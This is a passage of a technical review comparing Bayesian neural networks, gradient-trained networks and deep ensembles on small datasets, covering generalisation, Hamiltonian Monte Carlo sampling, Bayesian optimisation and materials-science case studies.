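*Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Islam, Deighan and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate marginal likelihood to shortlist architectures and held-out data to decide whether to accept any of them. The networks forecast a person's blood glucose from earlier glucose readings, meals and insulin doses. The procedure sorts candidate architectures into levels of increasing capacity and makes a shortlist at the lowest level. It then checks whether the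 shortlisted networks' forecasts and uncertainty meet a required standard on the held-out data. If none passes, it moves to the next level, and it may finish without accepting any network.

Islam and colleagues tested networks on simulated patients and on records from people with type 1 diabetes. They found that networks with a high posterior probability didn't always forecast well enough to pass validation. Shortlisting networks by marginal likelihood leaves fewer to validate, but the procedure still needs held-out data.

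Damianou and Lawrence's depth comparison also ranks fitted models, but it uses a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. In 2024, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* still listed as an open question whether such a bound can determine a model's depth and width.

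## How well do gradient-trained networks do with little data?

Damianou and Lawrence presented Bayesian inference as a way to use deep models when data is scarce, which suggests that gradient training would fail there. Later experiments mostly contradict that suggestion for accuracy, which is nearly all they measured. Networks with far more weights than examples often predict well after gradient training on a few hundred examples, and sometimes on a few dozen, though there are also clear failures.

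### Networks that can fit anything

The traditional reason to expect gradient-trained networks to fail with little data is that a network with too many weights can memorise its training examples without learning anything general. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by training the same networks on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones. A convolutional network called Inception, with 1.6 million weights, fitted every training image in both cases. It classified 85.8% of the test images correctly after training on the true labels, but only 9.8% after training on random ones, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give.

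On ImageNet, a larger network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each. For 150 images of 256 pixels, 556 weights are enough. The number of weights can't explain why the networks generalise, because the same network memorised random labels and generalised when trained on the true ones.

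Explicit precautions against overfitting don't explain it either, since Inception scored 85.8% without any. Adding weight decay and randomly cropping the images raised the score to about 89%. The architecture mattered much more, since a fully connected network with a similar number of weights also fitted the training set perfectly but scored only 52.4% on the test set.

### A hundred small tables

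CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so it is a poor test of learning from scarce data. In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) tested networks on 116 classification problems from the UCI collection, with a median of 601 training examples. They used the same architecture for every problem, ten hidden layers of 100 units, and did no tuning. The network had about 155 weights per training example on average. They trained it with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

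They compared the network with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random variation of the data. An earlier study of 147 classifiers had found random forests the most accurate on this collection. The forest beat the network on 72 of the 116 datasets, but by only 2.4 percentage points on average. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut the average difference to 1.5 points. The two methods differed widely on a few datasets. On one logic puzzle, the network scored 90.3% and the forest 62.9%, below the 65.0% from always choosing the most common class.

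A ten-layer network with no tuning was therefore only slightly worse than the best standard method. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) found that an infinitely wide network could close that gap.

Infinitely wide networks are easier to analyse because of how a gradient step on one example affects the others. Suppose training takes a small step to reduce the squared error on an example x′ with target y′. The prediction at another input x then changes by approximately

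η (y′ − f(x′)) Θ(x, x′), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here η is the step size and the gradients are with respect to the weights. Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much learning about x′ changes the prediction at x. Θ changes with the weights in an ordinary network but stays fixed in the infinite-width limit. The result of training then has an exact formula, which equals the average prediction of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. The Gaussian process for an infinitely wide Bayesian network has a different kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer.

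On 90 of the UCI datasets, a classifier using this kernel had an average accuracy of 81.95%, compared with 81.56% for random forests and about 81% for ordinary networks. It beat random forests on 42 datasets and lost on 40, so its advantage is small. Arora and colleagues also used the kernel in a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin. That combination isn't known to be equivalent to training an infinitely wide network, but their ordinary networks were within 5 percentage points of its accuracy on every dataset.

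They then trained on small random samples of CIFAR-10, using a convolutional version of the kernel and a 34-layer residual network. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training images | Residual network | Infinitely wide network, 14 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| 40 | 19.5% | 21.3% |
| 160 | 28.3% | 30.5% |
| 320 | 33.2% | 36.6% |
| 640 | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 48.9% |

The infinitely wide network did slightly better with fewer than about a thousand images. But with 160 photographs in ten classes, both were wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so a large dataset still matters a lot for this kind of problem.

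### Photographs with 20 examples per class

Linse and Martinetz (2022), in *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, trained VGG19, a convolutional network with 140 million weights, on the relatively simple problem of telling aeroplanes from motorbikes. They used no pretraining, no altered copies of the images and no explicit precautions against overfitting. With 20 training images of each class, or 3.5 million weights per image, the network reached about 95% accuracy on new images. With 200 training images, all three networks they tried reached 99%.

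The 95% partly reflects an easy task, since aeroplanes and motorbikes look very different. Linse and Martinetz don't give a simpler classifier's score on the same pair. Their other datasets are much harder, with about a hundred or more similar-looking classes. The older methods in the table are support vector machines that use hand-designed image features.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Best network | Older method |
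|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 100 | 67 | 68.8% | 48.7% |
| Birds | 200 | 30 | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Flowers | 102 | 10 | 40.5% | 43.0% |
| Cars | 196 | about 42 | 24.3% | 69.5% |

The networks did far better than guessing on every dataset. They clearly beat the older methods on aircraft and birds but failed on cars. With 20 images per class, every network classified fewer than 7% of the cars correctly, and with about 42 images per class, the best network was 45 percentage points behind a method from 2013. The shortage of examples evidently doesn't fully explain this failure, because the networks did better on birds with fewer images per class.

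Training from scratch has remained weak on photographs, and the problem still attracts research. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) describes competitions that give entrants 50 ImageNet images per class. *Escaping The Big Data Paradigm in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) refers to a "huge gap" on small image collections, including the flowers, between networks trained from scratch and those pretrained on large datasets.

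### Architecture, optimiser or both?

If a network can fit any labels, something else must explain why it learns a function that generalises. Zhang and colleagues point to gradient descent, whose effect is known in linear models. Each gradient in a linear model is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of those inputs. Training therefore finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

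In the earlier example with two identical inputs, gradient descent from (0, 0) reached the weights (1, 1), the shortest weight vector that fits the data. This vector is also the mean of the Bayesian posterior under the Gaussian prior. In this case, gradient training gives the benefit of the prior but does not estimate the uncertainty.

Deep networks have no equally simple rule, but there is good evidence that their preference for simple functions doesn't depend on the randomness in SGD. Wilson cites a 2021 experiment in which large residual networks did nearly as well with the exact gradient of the whole training set as with small random batches. The earlier experiment with randomly drawn weights showed that networks can generalise even without gradients. Wilson's explanation is that functions that generalise take up far more of the weight space than functions that overfit, and that adding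 weights increases this imbalance. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias because it makes some functions less likely without ruling any out. Gaussian processes also have a soft inductive bias, and Wilson notes that they often do best relative to other models on small datasets.

The optimiser still has a measurable effect. Mingard used Adam to train a network on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. Its average test error was 1.1% with batches of 32 images and 2.7% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for the larger batches reduced the error to 2.1%. These improvements are useful, but random guessing would be wrong half the time, so most of the network's ability to generalise did not depend on these settings.

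Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, found that architecture and training both push in the same direction. They measure the complexity of a fitted function f as

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖²

This is the squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input, averaged over the training examples. For f(x) = 2x it is 4. Adding a ripple of 0.1 sin(100x) changes the function's values by at most 0.1 but raises the average to about 54 if the inputs are spread evenly.

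Before training, deeper networks had lower complexity, because common ways of choosing the random starting weights make a deep network's output almost constant. Larger steps, smaller batches and weight decay kept the complexity lower during training. When a large network learned ten points on a parabola, its function started almost flat and bent only as much as needed to fit the points.

Olson and colleagues offer a different explanation: a single network acts like an ensemble. They split the last layer's weights into several parts that add up to the original, and required each part to classify all the training data correctly on its own. In a simulation with 400 noisy points, they found eight such parts. Each had a test accuracy between 79% and 82%, but the whole network scored 85% because the parts made partly different mistakes. Their analysis of real data covered only datasets that had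 at least 500 examples and where the network had fitted every training label, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens with 150 examples. On some datasets, the best part beat the whole network.

### How closely does SGD match a posterior?

SGD has a theoretical connection to Bayesian sampling. If gradient descent takes small steps and adds the right amount of random noise at each step, it keeps moving through the weight space and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. SGD is already noisy because each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size produces a stable distribution of weights around an optimum, and that suitable settings can make this distribution resemble the posterior.

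According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), stochastic gradient descent samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior only if its noise is equally strong in every direction, stays the same throughout training, and is the right size to match the posterior. In real networks the noise is stronger in some directions than others, and practitioners usually shrink the step size until the weights settle at one point.

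Mingard trained a million networks with SGD on 10,000 digit images, labelled odd or even, and recorded how each network labelled 100 test images. A network of this size could produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings. Mingard compared the results with a million draws from a Gaussian process approximation to the Bayesian posterior. Only 913 labellings appeared in both samples, but they accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the Bayesian draws.

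The agreement between gradient training and Bayesian inference is less certain for small datasets. It weakened as Mingard reduced the training set from 20,000 images to 1,000. But Mingard still found a fairly good match on 301 radar measurements of the upper atmosphere, with average errors of 4.6% for Adam and 5.4% for the Bayesian draws.

Noisy labels had a larger effect. With 20% of the digit labels randomised, the average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Bayesian draws. Labellings found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Gradient training still found nearly all the labellings with high posterior probability, but it also found many with very low posterior probability. Mingard attributes this to the posterior spreading over many more functions when labels are noisy, which gives the details of the optimiser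 more influence over which function it finds.

All these figures compare one trained network with one draw from the posterior. They don't measure the benefit of averaging predictions over many draws, which is the main reason for using Bayesian prediction.

### Does simplicity explain success?

Wilson argues that a preference for simple functions explains generalisation, and supports this with a guarantee. Choose a prior probability P(h) for every possible classifier h before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

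test error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

where the test error is the expected rate on new data. If the prior gives a classifier that takes K bits to describe a probability of 2⁻ᴷ, then simple classifiers get stronger guarantees. It doesn't matter how many weights the network has or whether it could have fitted random labels. Wilson cites a related result that limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

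The guarantee is almost useless for small datasets. Suppose a network fits all 150 training images in three classes, and we want a limit on its error rate that holds with 95% confidence. The network would have to compress to 188 bits, or about 24 bytes, for that limit to fall to 67%, the error rate of random guessing. Even a classifier with a prior probability of 1 would have a limit of 10%.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, question whether simplicity explains why deep networks predict well. In classical learning theory, training error is provably a reliable guide to test error if the whole class of models is simple, meaning that it can't fit arbitrary labels. The experiments with random labels rule out this explanation for deep networks. In newer accounts, training picks a simple function from a very complex class. Sterkenburg and colleagues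 know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good prediction without further assumptions.

They argue in part that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. For example, the functions sin(αx) have just one parameter, but with a suitable α they can fit arbitrary labels on sets of points of any size. They acknowledge guarantees like Wilson's, but point out that these are tight only if the functions that fit the data are also simple under the chosen prior, which depends on the problem.

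Wilson doesn't disagree with Sterkenburg and colleagues about the mathematics. The guarantee is valid, but it doesn't explain why real data should suit the prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible answers: the world is simple, people collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, or a preference for simplicity suits only particular kinds of data. They endorse none of these, but cite 2025 work by Teney and colleagues, which found that the inductive biases of ReLU networks are nearly ideal for classifying images and poor for tables. Olson and colleagues found that random forests beat the network on average but not on every table, which only weakly supports the third answer.

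Bayesian inference also depends on a prior that suits the problem, but the prior is explicit, which makes it easier to examine and change. A gradient-trained network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, starting weights and training settings together, and nobody chose that bias with a particular small dataset in mind.

### Confidence, architecture and chance

The studies on small datasets by Olson, Arora, Linse and their colleagues report accuracy, not log loss, so they don't show whether the networks' probabilities were reasonable. The probabilities may have been too extreme, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling its final outputs lowers the cross-entropy further. Training therefore keeps pushing the probabilities of the training labels towards 1, even for examples with wrong labels.

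A network can be quite accurate and still give worse probabilities, as measured by log loss, than assigning 50% to each of two classes. In an extreme case, a network is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its average log loss is 1.04 nats, compared with 0.42 if it stated 85% each time and 0.69 if it gave each class 50%.

A network with no training errors can still predict poorly on new examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if 15% of labels are unpredictable, such a network will be wrong on at least 15% of new examples, however large the training set is. Only held-out data can show how well it predicts, and a small dataset has few examples to hold out.

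Gradient training doesn't determine which architecture to use either. With 20 images per class, Linse and Martinetz found that VGG19 identified 36.6% of aircraft and ResNet-101 identified 25.0%. On birds, VGG19 identified 17.0% and ResNet-101 identified 22.5%. The best architecture for each dataset stayed the best as they added training images, so they suggested that the best choice depends on the type of data rather than the amount. They caution that this may not hold generally, and it doesn't show which architecture to use for a new problem. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that the marginal likelihood could in principle settle such comparisons if researchers knew how to compute it for these architectures.

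Finally, the result depends on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. Linse and Martinetz describe the variation between their five runs as small, and the standard deviation was about 1 point for most settings. But for VGG19 on the full set of cars it was 4.8 points, with an average of only 16.1%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trained a small convolutional network from scratch on 30 images eight times. The average accuracy was 63.6% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so one run could easily score 57% and another 70%. Fine-tuning a pretrained network instead cut the standard deviation to 1.2 points.

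Arora and colleagues suspect that this variation explains why their infinitely wide network did better on small datasets, since its predictions don't depend on a random start. Two ordinary networks that are each 95% accurate can also disagree on up to 10% of inputs, and a user who trains only one of them can't tell which inputs those are.

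## Do Bayesian neural networks predict better on small datasets?

Bayesian neural networks usually predict better than a single trained network on small datasets. They have also mostly predicted better than deep ensembles when the posterior was sampled carefully, but approximations that take less compute have often done worse than ensembles.

These comparisons need two kinds of score, because a model's predictions can be accurate while its confidence is too high or too low. To score accuracy, researchers use the share of correct answers or the root-mean-square error (RMSE). To score confidence, they mostly use the average log probability of the test outcomes, which is the negative of the log loss, so higher is better. This score also depends on accuracy. If every error and error bar halves, it rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the error bars match the errors no better than before.

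### The 2003 feature selection challenge

In the best-known early success, Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won a competition at the 2003 NIPS machine learning conference with an entry based on Bayesian neural networks. The competition's five two-class problems had between 100 and 6,000 training examples and between 500 and 100,000 features, many of which were decoys the organisers had added. Neal and Zhang reduced the number of features with simple statistical methods, then sampled the network weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). On some of the problems they also used a Bayesian clustering method.

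The winning competition entry combined Bayesian networks with a reduced set of features, and the win alone doesn't show how much each contributed. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman gave the same reduced features to several other methods. The Bayesian networks still had the best average rank, ahead of random forests and averages of ordinary networks trained on resampled data. However, some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the Bayesian networks took hours to run instead of minutes.

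### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at full scale

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, set out to get as close to the exact posterior as they could, whatever the computation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats a weight setting w as the position of a particle and gives the particle a random momentum m. The particle slides over a landscape with height −log[p(D | w) p(w)], so it tends to run downhill towards plausible settings, and its momentum carries it over bumps. In exact motion its total energy would stay constant:

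E = −log[p(D | w) p(w)] + ½‖m‖²

A computer moves the particle in many small steps, so the energy drifts slightly. At the end of each run, HMC accepts the new position with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)) and otherwise keeps the old one. This test corrects for the drift, so in the long run HMC visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set. For a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, each sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour on 512 specialised processors. The full run used as much computation as 60 million SGD passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks. Izmailov and colleagues tuned all the methods on validation data and trained without altered copies of the images.

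A single network classified 83.4% of the test images correctly, the ensemble 88.5% and HMC 89.6%. The ensemble achieved about four-fifths of HMC's improvement over one network. HMC also had the best average log probability, but the ensemble's predicted probabilities matched its success rates at least as well as HMC's did. HMC sampled the ordinary posterior, not an artificially sharpened "cold" one, and the test images were clean. On heavily corrupted images, even a single trained network could beat HMC.

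The same study included five regression problems from the UCI collection, with 277 to 10,740 training examples each. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted a mean and a standard deviation. Izmailov and colleagues tuned the prior variance and step size for HMC, and the weight decay, step size and training time for SGD. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

HMC typically had lower errors and higher log probabilities than the other methods tested, often by a wide margin. On the Boston housing data, with 455 training examples, two methods that approximate the posterior from the path of SGD had slightly lower errors than HMC but much lower log probabilities. The tests didn't include a deep ensemble, so they don't show whether averaging the predictions of several trained networks would have done as well.

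### What a deep ensemble averages

A sampling method approximates the Bayesian prediction with a plain average over M weight settings:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

A deep ensemble uses the same formula, but with the final weights from separate training runs instead of draws from the posterior. How well it approximates the Bayesian average depends on why the weights are uncertain.

In the earlier model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, both inputs were always 1 in training, so a huge dataset fixed only the sum of the weights, at 2. If each ensemble member starts from a random draw (a, b) from the prior and trains without weight decay, gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at w₁ = 1 + (a − b)/2. Across members, w₁ has mean 1 and variance 0.5, as it does in the posterior.

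For the line with one unknown slope and a single observation, y = 2 at x = 1, training reaches a slope of 2 from every start, so all the ensemble members agree. The posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of 0.71 because the observation is noisy, but the ensemble has no spread. An ensemble can find different solutions that fit the data, but it doesn't represent the uncertainty around each one.

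On CIFAR-10, the 50-network ensemble chose the same class as HMC for 91.5% of test images, compared with 85.5% for a single network. One HMC chain agreed with the other two on 94.0%, which is fairly close to the ensemble's figure. However, the ensemble's probabilities differed from HMC's by more than the chains' probabilities differed from one another.

When a Bayesian neural network predicts better than a single trained network, the whole improvement may come from averaging predictions over many sets of weights. A deep ensemble also averages predictions, so it is a fairer baseline for measuring what posterior inference adds.

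### Sampling from trained starting points

HMC can waste much of its time looking for weights that fit the data. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) avoid this search by training a deep ensemble and starting one sampling chain from each member. Their sampler moves through the space of possible weights at constant speed, changing only its direction, with a little randomness. It skips the accept-or-reject test and relies on small steps to limit the error. Each chain takes 60,000 steps whatever the dataset, so the running time is predictable.

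The sampler was tested on six UCI regression problems, using a network with two hidden layers of 16 units, and the results were averaged over three splits of the data. It ran with its default settings and a Gaussian prior of variance 1 for every weight. The baseline was the deep ensemble from which the sampler's chains started.

| Dataset | Rows | Ensemble RMSE | Sampled RMSE | Ensemble log probability | Sampled log probability |
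|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 1.62 | 2.86 |
| Building energy | 768 | 0.120 | 0.034 | 1.23 | 2.30 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 0.304 | 0.250 | −0.07 | 0.34 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 0.309 | 0.206 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Bike sharing | 17,379 | 0.251 | 0.236 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 0.742 | 0.702 | −1.02 | −0.75 |

Sampling improved both scores on every dataset. If both methods had equally well-calibrated Gaussian error bars, the gain in log probability would equal the logarithm of the ratio of their errors. This rough estimate accounts for 0.90 of the 1.24 nats gained on the yacht data, so most of that gain came from accuracy. It accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.26 nats gained on bike sharing, so sampling mainly improved the error bars there.

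Sampling cut the error on the building energy data by 72%, which seems more than averaging alone would achieve. Part of the improvement may come from the thousands of extra steps through weight space, if the starting networks were not fully trained. In that case, training the ensemble for longer would have narrowed the gap between it and sampling.

Adding more networks to the ordinary ensemble does not close the gap. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compares 10 sampled members with 125 ordinary ones, which take about the same computing time, on the airfoil data. The sampled members had an RMSE of 0.142 and an average log probability of 0.77, against 0.287 and 0.03 for the ordinary ensemble. This is strong evidence against spending the extra time on more networks. It doesn't rule out a fault that all the ordinary networks share,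 such as too little training, which adding members can't correct.

The ionosphere dataset, which has 351 radar records in two classes, is the clearest case of better confidence without better accuracy. Sommer and colleagues found that the deep ensemble and the sampled ensemble both classified 95.8% of test records correctly, but sampling raised the average log probability from −0.309 to −0.167. A single chain scored −0.168, so nearly all the gain came from exploring the weights around one trained network. Combining several starting points with sampling gave a clear benefit on MNIST, a far larger set of handwritten digits, where the sampled ensemble scored −0.129, compared with −0.179 for the deep ensemble and −0.209 for a single chain.

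*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization* also used the ionosphere dataset, comparing one sampled member with 8,000 ordinary networks. The sampled member used about a thousandth of the computation and had a higher average log probability, at −0.154 against −0.292 for the ordinary networks. It also classified 94.4% of records correctly, compared with 91.5%. If the test set was a fifth of the data, the difference in accuracy amounts to two records.

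Better samplers may also help us choose between networks. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) estimates marginal likelihoods while sampling small networks for five UCI classification tasks. Two sampling-based estimates agreed closely on all five tasks. The Laplace approximation gave poor estimates and did not consistently favour the same activation function.

### Choosing expensive experiments

In some applications, each data point comes from a costly experiment. A team that wants a better material to soak up oil spills, for example, must make and test a sample of each recipe it tries. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests by fitting a surrogate model to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the outcome of each untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and an acquisition rule uses both to choose the next test. A common rule picks the recipe with the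 greatest expected improvement over the best result so far. If the surrogate is overconfident, the search may settle on a mediocre recipe and never try better ones.

*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared surrogates on six synthetic problems, six realistic ones and several with very many inputs. Standard problems of this kind rarely involve more than about 600 data points, and most of the searches began with only ten. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. At every round, the researchers chose the prior variance and noise variance from nine combinations, using a random fifth of the results so far as a validation set. They judged each surrogate by the best value it found, averaged over ten trials.

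HMC was generally the best way to approximate the posterior of a network of ordinary width. On the synthetic problems, it did about as well as a standard Gaussian process, slightly worse on two and better on one with ten inputs. Deep ensembles consistently did worse than the other surrogates and stopped improving at visibly lower values on some problems. On the realistic problems, HMC usually found better values than the ensembles. A Gaussian process beat the networks on some of these problems and lost on others.

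Li and colleagues attribute the ensembles' weakness to a lack of variety. When they trained networks on fewer points from the same problem, separately trained networks had more similar weights, and the loss stayed fairly flat along the straight path between them. In further tests, the ensemble members sometimes disagreed less with fewer training points, although their uncertainty should have been greater. The line with one observation is an extreme case, since every training run ends at the same slope.

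The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because each of its five networks trained on a random 80% of the results, or only eight when there were ten. Training on different subsets adds some variety, but leaving out results is a serious drawback when there are so few. Changing the number of networks made little difference.

Li and colleagues separated accuracy from confidence by building hybrid surrogates that took their predictions from one model and their uncertainty from another. On problems with many inputs, the best combination used HMC's predictions and the Gaussian process's uncertainty, which suggests that HMC predicted better but estimated uncertainty less well. On problems with few inputs, substituting the Gaussian process's predictions or uncertainty did not improve HMC much.

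The most successful network surrogate was infinitely wide, which makes it a Gaussian process with an exact posterior. It did best on many problems with a large number of inputs. It can't learn features from the data, but its fixed kernel builds in strong assumptions that help when data is scarce. Li and colleagues suggest that a full Bayesian treatment of ordinary networks may often be unnecessary for this task.

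Bayesian averaging did not remove the need to choose an architecture either. When the researchers searched 200 combinations of architecture and settings for HMC, the results improved greatly on a pest control problem, moderately on a synthetic one and hardly at all on a problem about mobile phone coverage. The selected network had one hidden layer for pest control and five for phone coverage. The search required repeating the whole optimisation hundreds of times, which would be impractical if each result came from a real experiment.

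### What a crude posterior loses

Variational methods are much faster than HMC, but the most common version treats all the weights as independent, which can remove the uncertainty that makes averaging useful. In the earlier example of y = w₁ + w₂ + noise with 100 observations, the data determine the sum of the weights well but not their difference, so the posterior variance of w₁ is 0.50. The best approximation with independent weights gives w₁ a variance of 1/101, which is about fifty times too small.

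For a new input that uses only w₁, averaging over the exact posterior lowers the expected log loss by 0.048 nats compared with the MAP estimate. The independent approximation has the correct mean, but its predictions are almost the same as a point estimate's, and it achieves only about 5% of that gain.

The CIFAR-10 results show a similar loss in a real network. Variational inference with independent weights classified 86.5% of test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for the deep ensemble and 89.6% for HMC. A researcher who compared the ensemble only with variational inference would have concluded that the ensemble beats Bayesian inference.

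A poor sampler can worsen predictions just as much. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) ran several samplers on the same network with three hidden layers, starting from the same ten MAP solutions. On the building energy data, the sampler that used the full dataset at each step had an average log probability of 2.20, compared with 1.06 for a standard sampler that used random batches and made the same number of passes through the data. The standard sampler's error was also about two-thirds higher (0.053 against 0.032).

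Random batches pull the samples away from the true posterior because their noise is uneven across directions. The new method rescales the gradient to even out the noise, which raised the score to 2.02. It also adapts its step size for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, it classified 91.4% of images correctly, and a deep ensemble classified 90.0%. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%, but the average log probability improved from −0.99 to −0.77.

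The full gradient takes little time to compute on a dataset with a few hundred rows, so there is little reason to use random batches. This also makes accurate sampling most practical on small datasets. Approximate methods are harder to avoid with large pretrained models. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* reports tests on 170 datasets, in which sampling from a variational posterior over the weights of pretrained models for tabular data brought little or no improvement.

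### Energies of atomic structures

Materials scientists train networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom, because calculating these from quantum mechanics takes far longer. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compared two variational Bayesian networks with an ensemble of five ordinary networks on structures of titanium dioxide. One Bayesian network treated the weights as independent, and the other, called radial, linked them through a shared random scale.

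The networks had two hidden layers of 15 units and 2,642 parameters. An automated search tuned every method separately for each training set, and the researchers repeated the final training five times. They trained the networks on either 1,265 or 6,330 structures and tested them on the same 781. The table gives energy errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, with the smaller training set first.

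| Method | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 35 → 6 | 291 → 9 | −3.3 → −4.2 |
| Bayesian, independent weights | 54 → 21 | 259 → 39 | −0.5 → −2.9 |
| Bayesian, radial | 77 → 21 | 466 → 38 | 58 → −2.2 |

With the full training set, the ensemble was far more accurate and had the lowest log loss. With the smaller set, it still had the lowest average error, but the Bayesian network with independent weights had a slightly lower RMSE. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, so this Bayesian network evidently made fewer extreme mistakes. The pattern was stronger for forces. On the smaller set, the ensemble had an RMSE of 2.64 electronvolts per ångström, compared with 1.65 and 1.43 for the Bayesian networks. On the full set, the ensemble's RMSE was 0.37, compared with 0.71 and 0.58. Farris and colleagues say the prior limits the worst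 errors when data is scarce.

The radial network had a log loss of 58 because it made some very large errors on predictions with very small stated standard deviations. When a prediction is wrong by ten times its stated standard deviation, the squared error alone adds 50 nats to the loss for that example. Yet the radial network had the best calibration error of the three on the smaller set, 0.05 compared with 0.20 for the ensemble. Calibration error measures whether, for example, 90% of the outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals, but not how far outside the others fall.

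A model used to choose which structures to calculate next also needs to assign higher uncertainty to the predictions that are more likely to be wrong. On the smaller dataset, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.45 for the ensemble, 0.28 for the network with independent weights and 0.19 for the radial network.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 7,165 small organic molecules, using 80% for training. The Bayesian networks had slightly lower RMSEs, about 13 compared with 15, but the ensemble had a slightly lower average error and a much better log loss. Variational networks may therefore reduce large errors somewhat, but in these tests their uncertainty estimates were mostly worse than the ensemble's. Neither experiment included HMC, so neither shows how an accurate Bayesian posterior would have compared.

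### Does the advantage grow as data shrinks?

Sampling gained more than a nat on the two smallest of the six UCI regression datasets and about a quarter of a nat on the two largest, which seems to support the idea that Bayesian inference helps most when data is scarce. But the datasets also differ in noise, number of inputs and difficulty, so answering the question requires varying the number of examples within one problem.

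The titanium dioxide experiment did this, and the answer depended on the metric. When the training set shrank from 6,330 structures to 1,265, the Bayesian network with independent weights became more accurate relative to the ensemble. Its average energy error went from 3.5 times the ensemble's to 1.5 times, and its RMSE went from more than four times the ensemble's to about 11% below it. But the ensemble's lead in log loss grew from 1.3 to 2.8 nats. Two training sizes are too few to establish a trend, and 1,265 structures is still far more data than 150 images.

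The optimisation study suggests that HMC has a larger advantage on small datasets, but less directly. Deep ensembles did much better in a search that grew from 2,000 to 3,000 results than they did on the smaller problems. That search also had 200 inputs and a different objective, so the extra results may not explain the improvement. The comparison of trained weights varied the number of points within one problem, and it supports the explanation that ensembles lack variety when data is scarce. But it measured how similar the networks were, not how much better HMC predicted.

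In 2025, Sommer and colleagues also trained on subsets of different sizes from the protein data, but they measured only sampling time. The missing experiment would compare accurate sampling with a well-trained ensemble on progressively smaller subsets of the same data, down to the roughly 150 examples Damianou and Lawrence had in mind.

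## What happens when the prior or the likelihood is wrong?

Bayesian prediction has the lowest expected log loss only if tasks come from the assumed prior and outputs from the assumed likelihood. Real data never meet these conditions exactly. With n examples, the log posterior contains n likelihood terms but only one prior term, so the prior's relative influence falls roughly as 1/n. A wrong prior therefore does the most damage when examples are few. Collecting more data doesn't correct a wrong likelihood, because the same error enters with every example.

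### What a prior on weights implies

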